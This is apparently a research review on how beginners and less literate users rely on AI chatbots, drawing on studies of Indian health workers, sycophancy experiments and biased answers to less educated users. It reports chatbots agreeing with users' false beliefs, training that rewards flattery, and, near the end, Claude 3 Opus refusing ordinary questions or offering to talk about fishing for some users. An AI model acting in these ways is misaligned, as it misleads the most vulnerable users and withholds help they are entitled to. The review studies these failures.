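Interviews can uncover beliefs that an experiment would miss. Some ASHAs thought a person was writing the replies, and one deleted a question about menstruation because she assumed the man who had introduced the chatbot would read it. But interviews cannot measure how often people overrely on AI, because that requires knowing which answers were wrong and what each person did next, and people can't report errors they never noticed. These ASHAs may also have commented more favorably because Khushi Baby, the Indian non-profit that helped build the chatbot, had supplied their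 phones.

### AI as an authority

The ASHAs' trust fits a wider pattern in India. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, of whom 79% indicated that they accept AI decisions. The researchers call this "AI authority", a power to influence what people do without adequate evidence of what the system can do. ASHABot is a partial example because the ASHAs had gathered some evidence by testing it, but the government's name gave it extra credibility regardless of whether a particular answer was right. The survey measured general acceptance, so it does not show how many people would follow a particular wrong answer.

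Health workers held similar beliefs before today's chatbots existed. *It cannot do all of my work*, by Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, examined how community health workers in rural India saw AI health apps. According to a summary by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), the workers knew little about AI, were fairly open to it and often thought it could not be wrong. ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, describes what appears to be the same study. Twelve workers said that if an app gave wrong diagnoses, they would keep rechecking until it gave the answer they expected. One explained, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy."

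A worker who repeats a test until the app gives the result she expects is trusting her own expectation as well as the app, so she isn't simply obeying it. But repeating the test is a poor way to check the app's answer. Given the same information, the app may well repeat its mistake, and if its answers vary, she will stop at the one that matches her first guess.

Explanations did not clearly solve the problem of overreliance. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues showed health workers an AI prototype that predicted jaundice in newborns and explained its predictions. Potential benefits included helping workers learn and increasing patients' trust in both the workers and the AI. But Sehgal and colleagues note that workers widely misread even simple visual explanations. A worker could therefore misunderstand an explanation and still use it to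 convince a parent.

New users may also treat a tool as an authority when its designers didn't intend it to be one. Sehgal and colleagues gave 20 ASHAs a chatbot for practising difficult conversations about family planning. Several suggested playing its audio to patients' families or asking it for medical information. A chatbot accurate enough for practice may not be reliable enough for these uses.

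### What ASHAs did with wrong answers

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, directly tested whether 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan would rely on wrong answers. None of them had used a chatbot based on a large language model before. A researcher read the instructions aloud, and each ASHA looked at four mock WhatsApp exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice, which was wrong about half of the time.

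Two of the exchanges covered routine matters with a clear official answer, such as when a baby should get the tuberculosis vaccine. The other two covered situations where the official answer is hard to carry out, such as when a woman wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The researchers also varied the chatbot's name, picture and wording to give it one of four voices. The counts below combine both kinds of question and are calculated from the published percentages.

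| Chatbot's voice | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most local ASHAs do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| The health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All | 103 of 121 (85%) | 74 of 123 (60%) |

Overall, overreliance was 60% and underreliance was 15%. Overreliance was almost as high on routine questions (59%) as on contested ones (62%), even though the ASHAs' training had covered the routine answers. Years of experience in a job evidently don't guarantee that someone will reject a wrong answer about it.

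ASHAs preferred the fellow worker's voice in 53 of 61 comparisons with another voice, and they followed nearly all the advice given in it. One saw a message claiming that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule, but according to the message, another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she assumed the rule was new and "didn't think twice before agreeing".

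The health department's voice had the opposite effect, which is surprising if people defer to authority. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that its stiff, official tone made the women pause and compare the advice with their training. The women may also have resisted the official messages because they contained claims the women could check. One message said that under state guidelines, an ASHA should stop insisting once a family refuses, and a trained ASHA may know that this contradicts the guidelines. A story about a colleague who gave up on one family is much harder to reject because it could easily be true.

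If that is the reason, presenting advice as official protects only people who know the official rules. A patient who read the same false guideline would have nothing to compare it with and might believe it more because of its source. This would also explain why the government's name made ASHAs trust ASHABot more, since they often asked it about things they did not know.

The difference between 8% and 94% is too large to be due to chance. But the ASHAs saw only 25 wrong answers in the official voice, and some of those errors may have been easier to spot because the questions were not perfectly balanced across the voices. The women were also only saying what they would do. Some may have said yes to please the researcher, although that would not explain why they rejected nearly all of the wrong official answers.

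### Voice assistants for people who read with difficulty

Voice assistants let people ask for information without reading or typing. *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty, 2021) tested a Hindi voice assistant for farming questions with three maids, a washerwoman and a gardener. All five had difficulty reading, two had never been to school and one had never used a phone. After a demonstration, each got a satisfactory answer within two or three attempts.

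Participants preferred the versions of the assistant that had a cartoon face and greeted them by name. But their trust ratings after each conversation depended most on whether the assistant had understood them and given a suitable answer. If it had not understood them, they always rated it low, whichever version they had used.

This is reassuring because it shows that complete beginners don't trust a machine unconditionally. But the participants were reacting to a failure that anyone can notice. They could tell whether a reply was about rice, but none of the five worked as a farmer, so they may not have known whether it gave the right month for sowing. Better speech recognition could therefore raise people's trust without making the replies more factually accurate. With only five participants, the study can suggest this problem but not show how common it is.

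Speech is not always the best choice for weak readers. Aribandi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with low literacy or little digital experience completed the most tasks with graphical interfaces, while those comfortable with speaking found voice easiest. The researchers recommended combining the two. Spoken answers are also hard to skim. Tomasz, the plumber who reads slowly, could listen to the five paragraphs about his boiler, but he would have to hear three of them before the safety warning.

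### People who seek digital help in a richer country

Research on people who seek help with digital skills in richer countries could show whether the Indian findings apply more widely. Kim, Sim and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Digital Literacy Support*, interviewed 22 residents of Maryland in the United States who had used such help at places like libraries and community centres. The interviewees were keen to get help from AI because it is instant, private and available in many languages. The researchers conclude that the interviewees trusted AI too much and overlooked its ethical risks, such as risks to privacy.

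However, these participants were far from typical beginners. All were between 25 and 44, 20 were men, 20 worked full-time, and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree. Someone like Margaret, the retired librarian who has never owned a smartphone, would have been a better test. Overlooking a privacy risk also differs from following a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which people unfamiliar with AI tended to judge its output as less accurate, yet were less likely to raise concerns about it. If that is common, we can't assume that new users believe an answer because they don't question it.

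### Why errors can cost more

A chatbot's mistake can do more damage in a village than in a city because fewer people there can catch it. One ASHA in the study by Wadhwa and colleagues said that her supervisor was often a few kilometres away and that she rarely had a phone signal at the childcare centre where she worked. When she had a question, she looked for another ASHA or travelled to the health centre. If the other ASHA had asked the same chatbot, her advice would only repeat the chatbot's answer.

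Sharing devices can spread errors and hide them. ASHAs outside the study sent questions through colleagues who had ASHABot, and two of the nurses answered questions on each other's phones. Many of the workers regularly deleted their chats because their phones filled up, so they could not reread the deleted answers or show them to a doctor. Lack of privacy can also make the answers worse. One ASHA did not ask about domestic violence because she feared that someone could trace the question to her. A woman who borrows her husband's phone may leave out an embarrassing symptom and get advice for the wrong problem.

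Speech recognition adds errors before the model starts to answer. The Hindi words for "breath" and "mother-in-law" sound alike, and ASHABot's software once transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a slow mother-in-law. GPT-4's response pointed out the likely error. ASHABot also showed users the transcript of their question whenever it could not answer. That helps when people can already see that something failed, but a transcription error that still makes sense, such as the name of a different vaccine, is more dangerous because the answer will look normal. One ASHA avoided spoken questions about vaccines for this reason.

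In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) measured how speech-recognition errors affect their voice agent, which fills in a form over the phone to enrol Hindi-speaking mothers, many of whom cannot read, in a health programme. Five women recorded answers in quiet and noisy conditions, some of them speaking unusually fast or slowly. When five leading models received perfect transcripts, they filled in more than 99% of the fields correctly. When they received transcripts from speech-recognition software, their accuracy fell by 7 to 16 percentage points, depending on the software. With the worst combination of model and software, it fell by 41 points.

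Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. FormBharo rejects a phone number that doesn't have ten digits, but it can't detect a wrong digit in a ten-digit number. If a digit were wrong, the mother would hang up believing she had enrolled, and her messages might go to a stranger.

Language causes further problems. An early version of ASHABot translated "ASHA" as "hope", its ordinary meaning in Hindi, and then could not answer the question. Testers also found the chatbot's Hindi "too pure", or too formal for everyday use, and its speech recognition sometimes failed on regional dialects. Most of the ASHAs also spoke Mewari, a regional language. Assistants probably do worse in languages with fewer speakers than Hindi, since developers have much less text and speech to train them on.

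### Is a fallible assistant better than no expert?

A common reply to these worries is that many people would otherwise have no expert to ask, and the studies of ASHAs give this some support. Distance made it hard for the women to get help, and so did their fear of looking ignorant. One stopped asking about her errors after a supervisor humiliated her in front of 15 colleagues over a typing mistake. Another accidentally swapped two babies' vaccines on a chaotic day and asked ASHABot what to do. She said that she would otherwise have gone back to the children's homes again and again to check on them.

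Wadhwa and colleagues nevertheless argue that overreliance is the worse error. They write that an ASHA who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, her colleagues and her supervisor, while one who follows a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That is convincing when she has good alternatives, but without them, rejecting good advice may mean that a sick child gets no treatment.

A rough calculation shows how much the assistant's accuracy matters. Suppose that, however accurate it is, ASHAs follow 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, as they did in the experiment.

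| Accuracy of the assistant | Right answers followed, out of 100 given | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77 | 6 | 13 |
| 70% | 60 | 18 | 3 |

ASHAs would be better off without the more accurate assistant only if a wrong answer did more than about 13 times as much harm as a right answer did good. But a right answer does good only if the person would otherwise have been wrong. If an experienced ASHA already knew four-fifths of what the assistant got right, only about 15 of its 77 right answers would help her, or between two and three for each wrong one. The case for an assistant is therefore strongest for people who know little and have nobody to ask, although they are also the least able to spot its mistakes.

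The argument that users lack alternatives also doesn't apply to those who have someone to ask, such as the ASHAs who said they would believe ASHABot over their nurse. They would be replacing a trained person's judgement with the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot should be compared with the nurse, who may or may not be more accurate, rather than with having no help.

Only trials that measure what happens to people can show whether AI advice helps or harms them overall. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues ran a randomised trial that compared an AI adviser for small businesses with a written business guide. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, but those who had been struggling, and who most needed advice, did worse than they would have with the guide. The trial identified struggling entrepreneurs by their business results, not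 by their reading or digital skills. They may have followed more bad advice, but they may also have faced harder problems or had less money to act on good suggestions.

Health advice may work differently because more health questions have a right answer. The large British trial of chatbots for medical decisions found no benefit over people's usual sources, but the comparison group could search the web and read the National Health Service's website.

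A trial in Nigeria comes closer to the situation the argument describes. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* announces a free phone line that lets health workers in Kano and Oyo states ask a question aloud and hear an AI's answer. It works on a basic phone without an internet connection. According to PATH's description of the trial, *CHEWA*, these workers often lack complete and timely information. The trial will examine both their decisions and their patients' safety. An average improvement would strengthen the case for such assistants, but it could hide the kind of split that appeared in Kenya, so the results for the least skilled workers need separate attention.

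## Does sycophancy harm beginners more?

Sycophancy probably harms beginners more, mainly because they have more mistaken beliefs for a model to agree with. Experiments show that an agreeable chatbot can leave beginners' mistakes uncorrected, and that models' answers get worse when a user mentions a wrong guess. But none of these experiments compared beginners with experts, so this conclusion is partly an inference. In personal quarrels, where nobody can look up the right answer, an AI's approval seems to sway frequent and infrequent AI users about equally.

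### Why models learn to agree

Developers often train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they preferred. This rewards accuracy only as far as the raters can recognise it. If raters also enjoy hearing that they are right, it rewards agreement too.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update made it too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had wanted to make the model more intuitive. It blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened an older signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". Some kinds of feedback therefore encourage agreement more than others. A thumbs-up records how an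 answer feels at the time, so the man who asked about his old antibiotics could give one days before he found out that they had done nothing for his cold.

Raters who cannot check an answer may reward agreement more, because they must judge the answer mostly by how it sounds. The lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, for example, rated an AI's weaker medical answers almost as highly as its better ones. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. The figures below are invented.

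| Rater | Approves if the model agrees | Approves if the model corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Can check the fact | 20% | 80% |
| Cannot check it | 70% | 50% |

If *s* is the share of raters who cannot check the answer, raters approve of agreement 20 + 50*s* percent of the time and correction 80 − 30*s* percent of the time. The two rates are equal when *s* is 75%. Above that, training on these ratings would teach the model to agree with false beliefs. A developer who pays experts to rate answers will probably stay well below that level, but one who uses ratings from the public may not, since people mostly ask about things they don't already know.

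A model could get even higher ratings by agreeing with users who write like beginners and correcting everyone else. It would win approval from 70% of beginners and 80% of experts, compared with 50% and 80% if it always corrected mistakes. The average rating would rise, but beginners would get worse answers, so good average ratings don't prove that a model serves beginners well. This behavior is a prediction from the incentives, and we can't take it as evidence that any assistant in use behaves this way.

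### An experiment with machine-learning students

Beginners' questions often contain a mistaken assumption. Someone who suspects the wrong cause of a problem asks how to fix that cause, and the chatbot explains how. The explanation makes the suspicion look right, so the next question builds on it.

Bo and colleagues tested how this affects people's work. They recruited 24 undergraduates at one university who knew the basics of machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, but were not experts. The students averaged about three out of five on a quiz. Each had to fix two faulty programs, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted wine quality.

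The researchers had planted four errors in each program. In the income data, for example, low earners outnumbered high earners by ten to one, so a program could look accurate while missing most of the high earners. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with a chatbot.

Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more critical one for the other. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each question, another model gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them. The critical chatbot had no such instruction and tended to use the list to point out the student's mistakes.

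To measure performance, the researchers compared each student's improvement with the best they could have achieved:

Share of possible improvement = (student's score − starting score) ÷ (score with all errors fixed − starting score)

| | Sycophantic chatbot | Critical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible improvement | 5% | 49% |
| Share of work spent following bad advice | 47% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | No clear change | Moved towards the truth |
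| Beliefs that were right at the start | No clear change | No clear change |

The 5% is small enough that it could be due to chance. Results also varied widely, and some students must have made their programs worse.

Students rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their figures don't clearly show that students who used the sycophantic chatbot became surer of their mistakes. Those students missed a chance to learn, because the sycophantic chatbot failed to correct misconceptions that the critical one weakened. The number of correct beliefs didn't clearly differ between the chatbots, so the critical one mainly changed how sure students were.

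One student began with a misguided question about the wine program. The sycophantic chatbot confirmed the idea and supplied irrelevant code. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more turns failing to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

The students' questions contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots, and the students relied on the chatbots' advice for about the same share of their work. In the formula for expected harm, the sycophantic chatbot raised the chance that the model errs, but there was no clear sign that it raised the chance that the user follows an error. Beginners can therefore suffer more from sycophancy because they have more misconceptions, even if they are no more gullible than other people.

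The experiment included no experts, but an expert whose questions contained few misconceptions would presumably have got similar help from both chatbots. On 80 questions that contained misconceptions, an AI judge found the critical chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic chatbot's 23% of the time. On 80 open questions without misconceptions, it found no clear difference.

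The difference between the chatbots was larger than most people would encounter in practice. Ordinary assistants do not receive a list of the user's misconceptions, and few are instructed never to disagree. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have exaggerated the effect. They also encouraged students to include their own theories in their questions. In trial runs, people who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots. Beginners with no theory may therefore be safer than people who know enough to form a wrong one.

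Experience with AI seemed to protect students somewhat. If the published equation codes infrequent chatbot use as 0 and frequent use as 1, as is usual, sycophancy lowered belief scores by about 22 points for infrequent users and about 4 for frequent users. This is the most direct evidence that sycophancy does more harm to people who are newer to AI, but it is fragile because only nine of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily. All the students were between 20 and 23 and could read technical English, so the experiment can show the effects of subject knowledge and, at most, AI experience, but not how sycophancy affects people who read with difficulty.

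### Do people notice?

When the researchers asked how the two chatbots had differed, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described nothing related to sycophancy. Twelve noticed no difference, and five mentioned something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they felt that the critical chatbot had offered more alternatives and that they had improved the program more with it. They might have noticed more if they had spent longer with each chatbot.

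Several students blamed themselves. One thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because the student's own questions were uninformed. Some of Khurana and colleagues' participants similarly blamed themselves for an assistant's mistakes. The students' questions did contain mistakes, but so did their questions to the critical chatbot, and that chatbot corrected them.

Correcting users can also make a good chatbot less popular. The critical chatbot correctly told one student that the income program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned its examples too closely to work well on new ones. The student did not believe this, ignored the suggested fix and rated the chatbot less reliable as a result. If that rating had been a thumbs-down in ChatGPT, it would have counted against the better answer.

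People who notice sycophancy often rely on things that beginners lack. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users spotted the problem when ChatGPT gushingly praised ordinary questions. Others asked about things they already knew, compared the answers with books or other chatbots, or caught ChatGPT contradicting itself. One person using it to plan a business suggested deliberately bad ideas, and it supported them all.

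Anyone can notice gushing praise, but the other ways of detecting sycophancy require subject knowledge, a second source or some skill at testing a chatbot. Beginners are therefore more likely to notice flattery than quiet agreement with a mistake. Some students in Bo and colleagues' study said they treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign. That habit would not help if a chatbot calmly supplied code for the wrong problem.

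The forum's members chose to discuss sycophancy, so their posts can't show how many users notice it. They disagreed about whether it was always bad. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma said they wanted an affirming response. That is reasonable when someone needs comfort, but harder to defend when the same person is asking whether to stop taking a medicine.

### When a student mentions a guess

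Models can shift their answers towards a user's guess even when not told to agree. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and in some runs added a guess from an imaginary student. The student might ask, "Is it distance decay?", or mention two possible answers.

The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, was right 68% of the time when the student mentioned no answer. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. On one question, it gave the right answer a probability of 64% and one of the wrong answers 21%, but the probability of that wrong answer rose to 99% when the student asked about it.

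Larger models shifted less with the hints they were given. The difference between the most and least helpful hints was about 30 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 8 points for GPT-4o. But the full GPT-4.1 shifted more than the older GPT-4o, so newer models weren't always better.

Sycophantic models give better answers to students who already know more. Suppose two students always mention a guess, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 30%. A model that always agreed with them would be right 80% of the time for the first student and 30% for the second.

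Accuracy of the answers = share of right guesses × accuracy after a right guess + share of wrong guesses × accuracy after a wrong guess

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Student who guesses right 80% of the time | 77% | 86% |
| Student who guesses right 30% of the time | 62% | 82% |

The table uses the largest effects Arvin found and assumes GPT-4o's 8 points split evenly between right and wrong guesses. The accuracy of the answers the two students get differs by 15 points with the smaller model and by 4 with the larger one.

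The stronger student gains less than the table suggests, since an answer that confirms a right guess adds only reassurance. The weaker student's loss is more serious, because a student who guesses wrong has more need of the right answer. When the student mentions a wrong guess, GPT-4.1 nano gives the right answer only about 53% of the time, compared with 68% when the student doesn't mention a guess.

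Arvin notes that OpenAI sometimes uses smaller models for people without a ChatGPT subscription. First-time users are probably less likely to pay for one, so they may get the models most swayed by a user's guess. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are more accurate, so a guess should change fewer answers. The effect comes only from the guess, unlike the lower accuracy some models show for users described as less educated.

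### Can newcomers learn to prevent it?

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested people much closer to first-time users. Their 60 participants, from Australia, Britain, Ireland and the United States, had limited experience of chatbots and were 50 years old on average. In each of four imaginary survival situations, participants ranked items by importance, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then ranked them again. The researchers compared the rankings with experts' rankings.

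People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts said did not belong. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the assistant's recommendations. When the assistant repeated more of a person's errors, that person's final ranking also tended to be less accurate.

Some of this apparent agreement may have other causes. Models may tend to pick the same wrong items as people. Koyuturk and colleagues also suggest that a model may repeat an item because its earlier appearance in the conversation makes it a more likely continuation of the text. The user gets the same bad advice either way, but training a model to be less sycophantic would not necessarily fix this repetition.

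After two of the tasks, everyone watched a short AI literacy video that warned about sycophancy. A control group then learned five general tips for writing clearer prompts. The others learned five ways to counter sycophancy, such as keeping their own assumptions out of prompts and asking the assistant to criticise their ideas and give evidence.

After the anti-sycophancy training, the odds that the assistant copied a user's wrong item into exactly the same position fell by about three-quarters relative to the control group. But the assistant did not clearly repeat fewer wrong items overall, and people's final rankings did not clearly improve. The trained group had also started with more of this exact copying, so part of the fall may be a return to a more typical level.

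Training may still help. The control group had also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment didn't compare training with no training, and with 60 people it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the advice to leave assumptions out of questions may be hardest to follow for those who need it most, because people have to recognise an assumption before they can leave it out, and a beginner's mistaken belief usually feels like a fact.

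### Advice about personal conflicts

Subject knowledge should matter less when someone asks who was right in a quarrel, because nobody can look that up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how models validate people who ask for personal advice and how the validation affects them (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

They first compared how 11 models and people responded to general requests for advice. The models approved of what the user had done or planned to do in about 87% of the answers that took a clear position, compared with 39% for human replies. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

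The models differed from people more in how rarely they objected than in how often they approved. Most answers took no clear position, and the percentages above exclude them. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), has counts that allow a comparison with those answers included.

| Share of all answers to requests for advice | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly approved | 19% | 12% |
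| Clearly disapproved | 2% | 19% |
| Took no clear position | 79% | 68% |

This version of GPT-4o came out before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so withdrawing the update removed an extreme case of sycophancy but left the underlying tendency in place.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions in it. In one such conflict, someone had shared the news of a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

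People who got approval felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Participants nevertheless preferred the AI that approved of them. After discussing a real conflict, they trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Training on that preference would reward sycophancy. Participants also called the approving AI objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so these users did not seem to notice sycophancy either.

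The experiments compare being told you were right with being told you were wrong, without a neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The analyses in the earlier version found no reliable differences in how much approval swayed people based on how often they used AI or how many AI models they had heard of. In one experiment with imagined conflicts, people with positive attitudes to AI were more easily convinced that they were right, but this did not clearly happen when people discussed their own conflicts. Approval also seemed to affect willingness to make amends slightly less among people who had used AI more. That would fit the pattern among Bo and colleagues' students, but with so many comparisons it could easily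 be chance.

These analyses don't include education, so they can't show whether approval sways less educated people more. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible. That seems fair for people who take part in online studies, but probably few of them are completely new to AI.

Approval had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that some newcomers could be at greater risk. Someone like Ana, who believes that experts have checked her assistant's answers, might take its approval as impartial. But people judged the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

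Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them. The reply influenced them about as much as when they thought a person had written it.

### Warmer models, worse answers

A developer might want an assistant for nervous beginners to sound warm and encouraging, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy. Their study, first titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

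The researchers rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the results and then asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some questions included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, or a statement about the user's feelings.

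| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | About 7 |
| The question and sadness | 12 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12 |
| The question and admiration for the model or deference to it | 5 |

Warmth seems to be responsible, rather than the extra training. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Instructing models to be warm had a similar effect to training them, but a weaker and less consistent one. Almost all the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

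A warm model therefore serves a worried patient who is mistaken about a symptom especially badly. Beginners are not always worried, but they are more likely to be mistaken. The last row of the table is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a deferential manner alone does not make a warm model less accurate.

No users took part in this study, so it doesn't show whether people believe the extra errors. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, which did test people's reactions, making a reply friendlier without changing its verdict had no clear effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Together, the two studies suggest that the risk of warmth comes more from the errors it adds to a model's answers than from making those answers more persuasive.

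### Are beginners worse off?

The table shows the steps by which sycophancy turns a user's factual mistake into harm. The evidence that each step happens is stronger than the evidence that it happens more often to beginners.

| Step | Evidence that it happens | Is it worse for beginners? |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions a mistaken belief | Strong | Almost certainly, because they hold more of them |
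| The model goes along with it | Strong, though weaker for larger models | Possibly, if they use smaller or warmer models |
| The user acts on the answer | One experiment with 24 students | Unknown, because nobody compared them with experts |
| The user doesn't notice | The same experiment, and users' own accounts | Probably, because noticing often takes knowledge |

The first row provides the main argument, which needs little experimental support. If two people follow a chatbot equally readily and it agrees with both equally often, the one with twice as many mistaken beliefs will have twice as many confirmed. This gap would exist even without the differences in the other rows, which would widen it.

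This reasoning applies to people who know little about a subject, and less clearly to people who are new to AI. An experienced doctor who has never used a chatbot, for example, would bring few false beliefs about medicine for it to confirm. The evidence on people new to AI is limited to a few infrequent users among the 24 students and a weak hint from Cheng and colleagues.

Sycophancy could harm people who read or write with difficulty either less or more than other users. They may type or speak short questions that contain no theory for a model to agree with. But they may also find it harder to check the answer against another source, so they could believe a mistake for longer if a model confirms it. Deepak, the accountant, writes long, careful messages that explain exactly what he thinks his symptoms mean, so a sycophantic assistant could leave him worse off than someone who can barely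 describe the pain.

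## Do models give worse answers to less educated users?

Some models from 2024 gave less accurate answers when a short biography described the user as poorly educated, and one of them often refused to answer. Newer models seem much less affected by a stated lack of schooling. But they still tend to leave more out when someone words a question in plain or clumsy language or asks for short answers.

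These experiments test only models, so they can show whether a model makes more errors for some users, but not whether those users follow the wrong answers.

### One question, several users

The basic method is to ask a model the same question many times, changing only the description of the person asking. The right answer is the same for everyone, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the description.

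Perez and colleagues used this method in 2022 with users described as "very educated" or "very uneducated". They used the word "sandbagging" for a model's tendency to endorse misconceptions when the user seems less educated, though it now more often means deliberately doing badly on a test. They did not report how the models did without a description, so their results can't show whether answers became less accurate for the uneducated user or more accurate for the educated one.

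Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added that baseline in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, published in 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. Each question came either alone or after a biography of the user. In the biographies, Dr Sharon Williams was a neuroscientist with a doctorate from Harvard. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixed old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, had little schooling and wrote in broken English.

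On TruthfulQA, all three models were clearly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On SciQ, Claude showed the clearest drop for less educated users. Overall, accuracy dropped most for users like Alexei, who had both little schooling and limited English.

However, Jimmy differs from Dr Williams in much more than education, including his grammar, hobbies and home. So the researchers ran a smaller test with pairs of biographies that had very similar wording and the same hobbies but different levels of education. The table shows the share of questions each model got right.

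| | No biography | Educated American | Less educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 96% | 94% | 92% | 95% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78% | 77% | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 89% | 67% | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44% | 48% | 46% | 48% | 50% |

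In these closer comparisons, only Claude 3 Opus consistently gave worse answers to less educated users. GPT-4 showed no clear difference, although it lost two or three points on SciQ with another set of less educated biographies. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ for the educated American than for the less educated one, so any biography seems to have disrupted it. The gap depends heavily on the model, and the paper's larger effects partly reflect how the biographies were worded. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results.

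### Refusals and mockery

Claude 3 Opus refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans, so a lack of schooling alone did not make it refuse more. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from any group.

The refused topics included nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the attacks of 11 September 2001. When asked which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude said this was a question for a doctor and offered to talk about fishing or old cars instead. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

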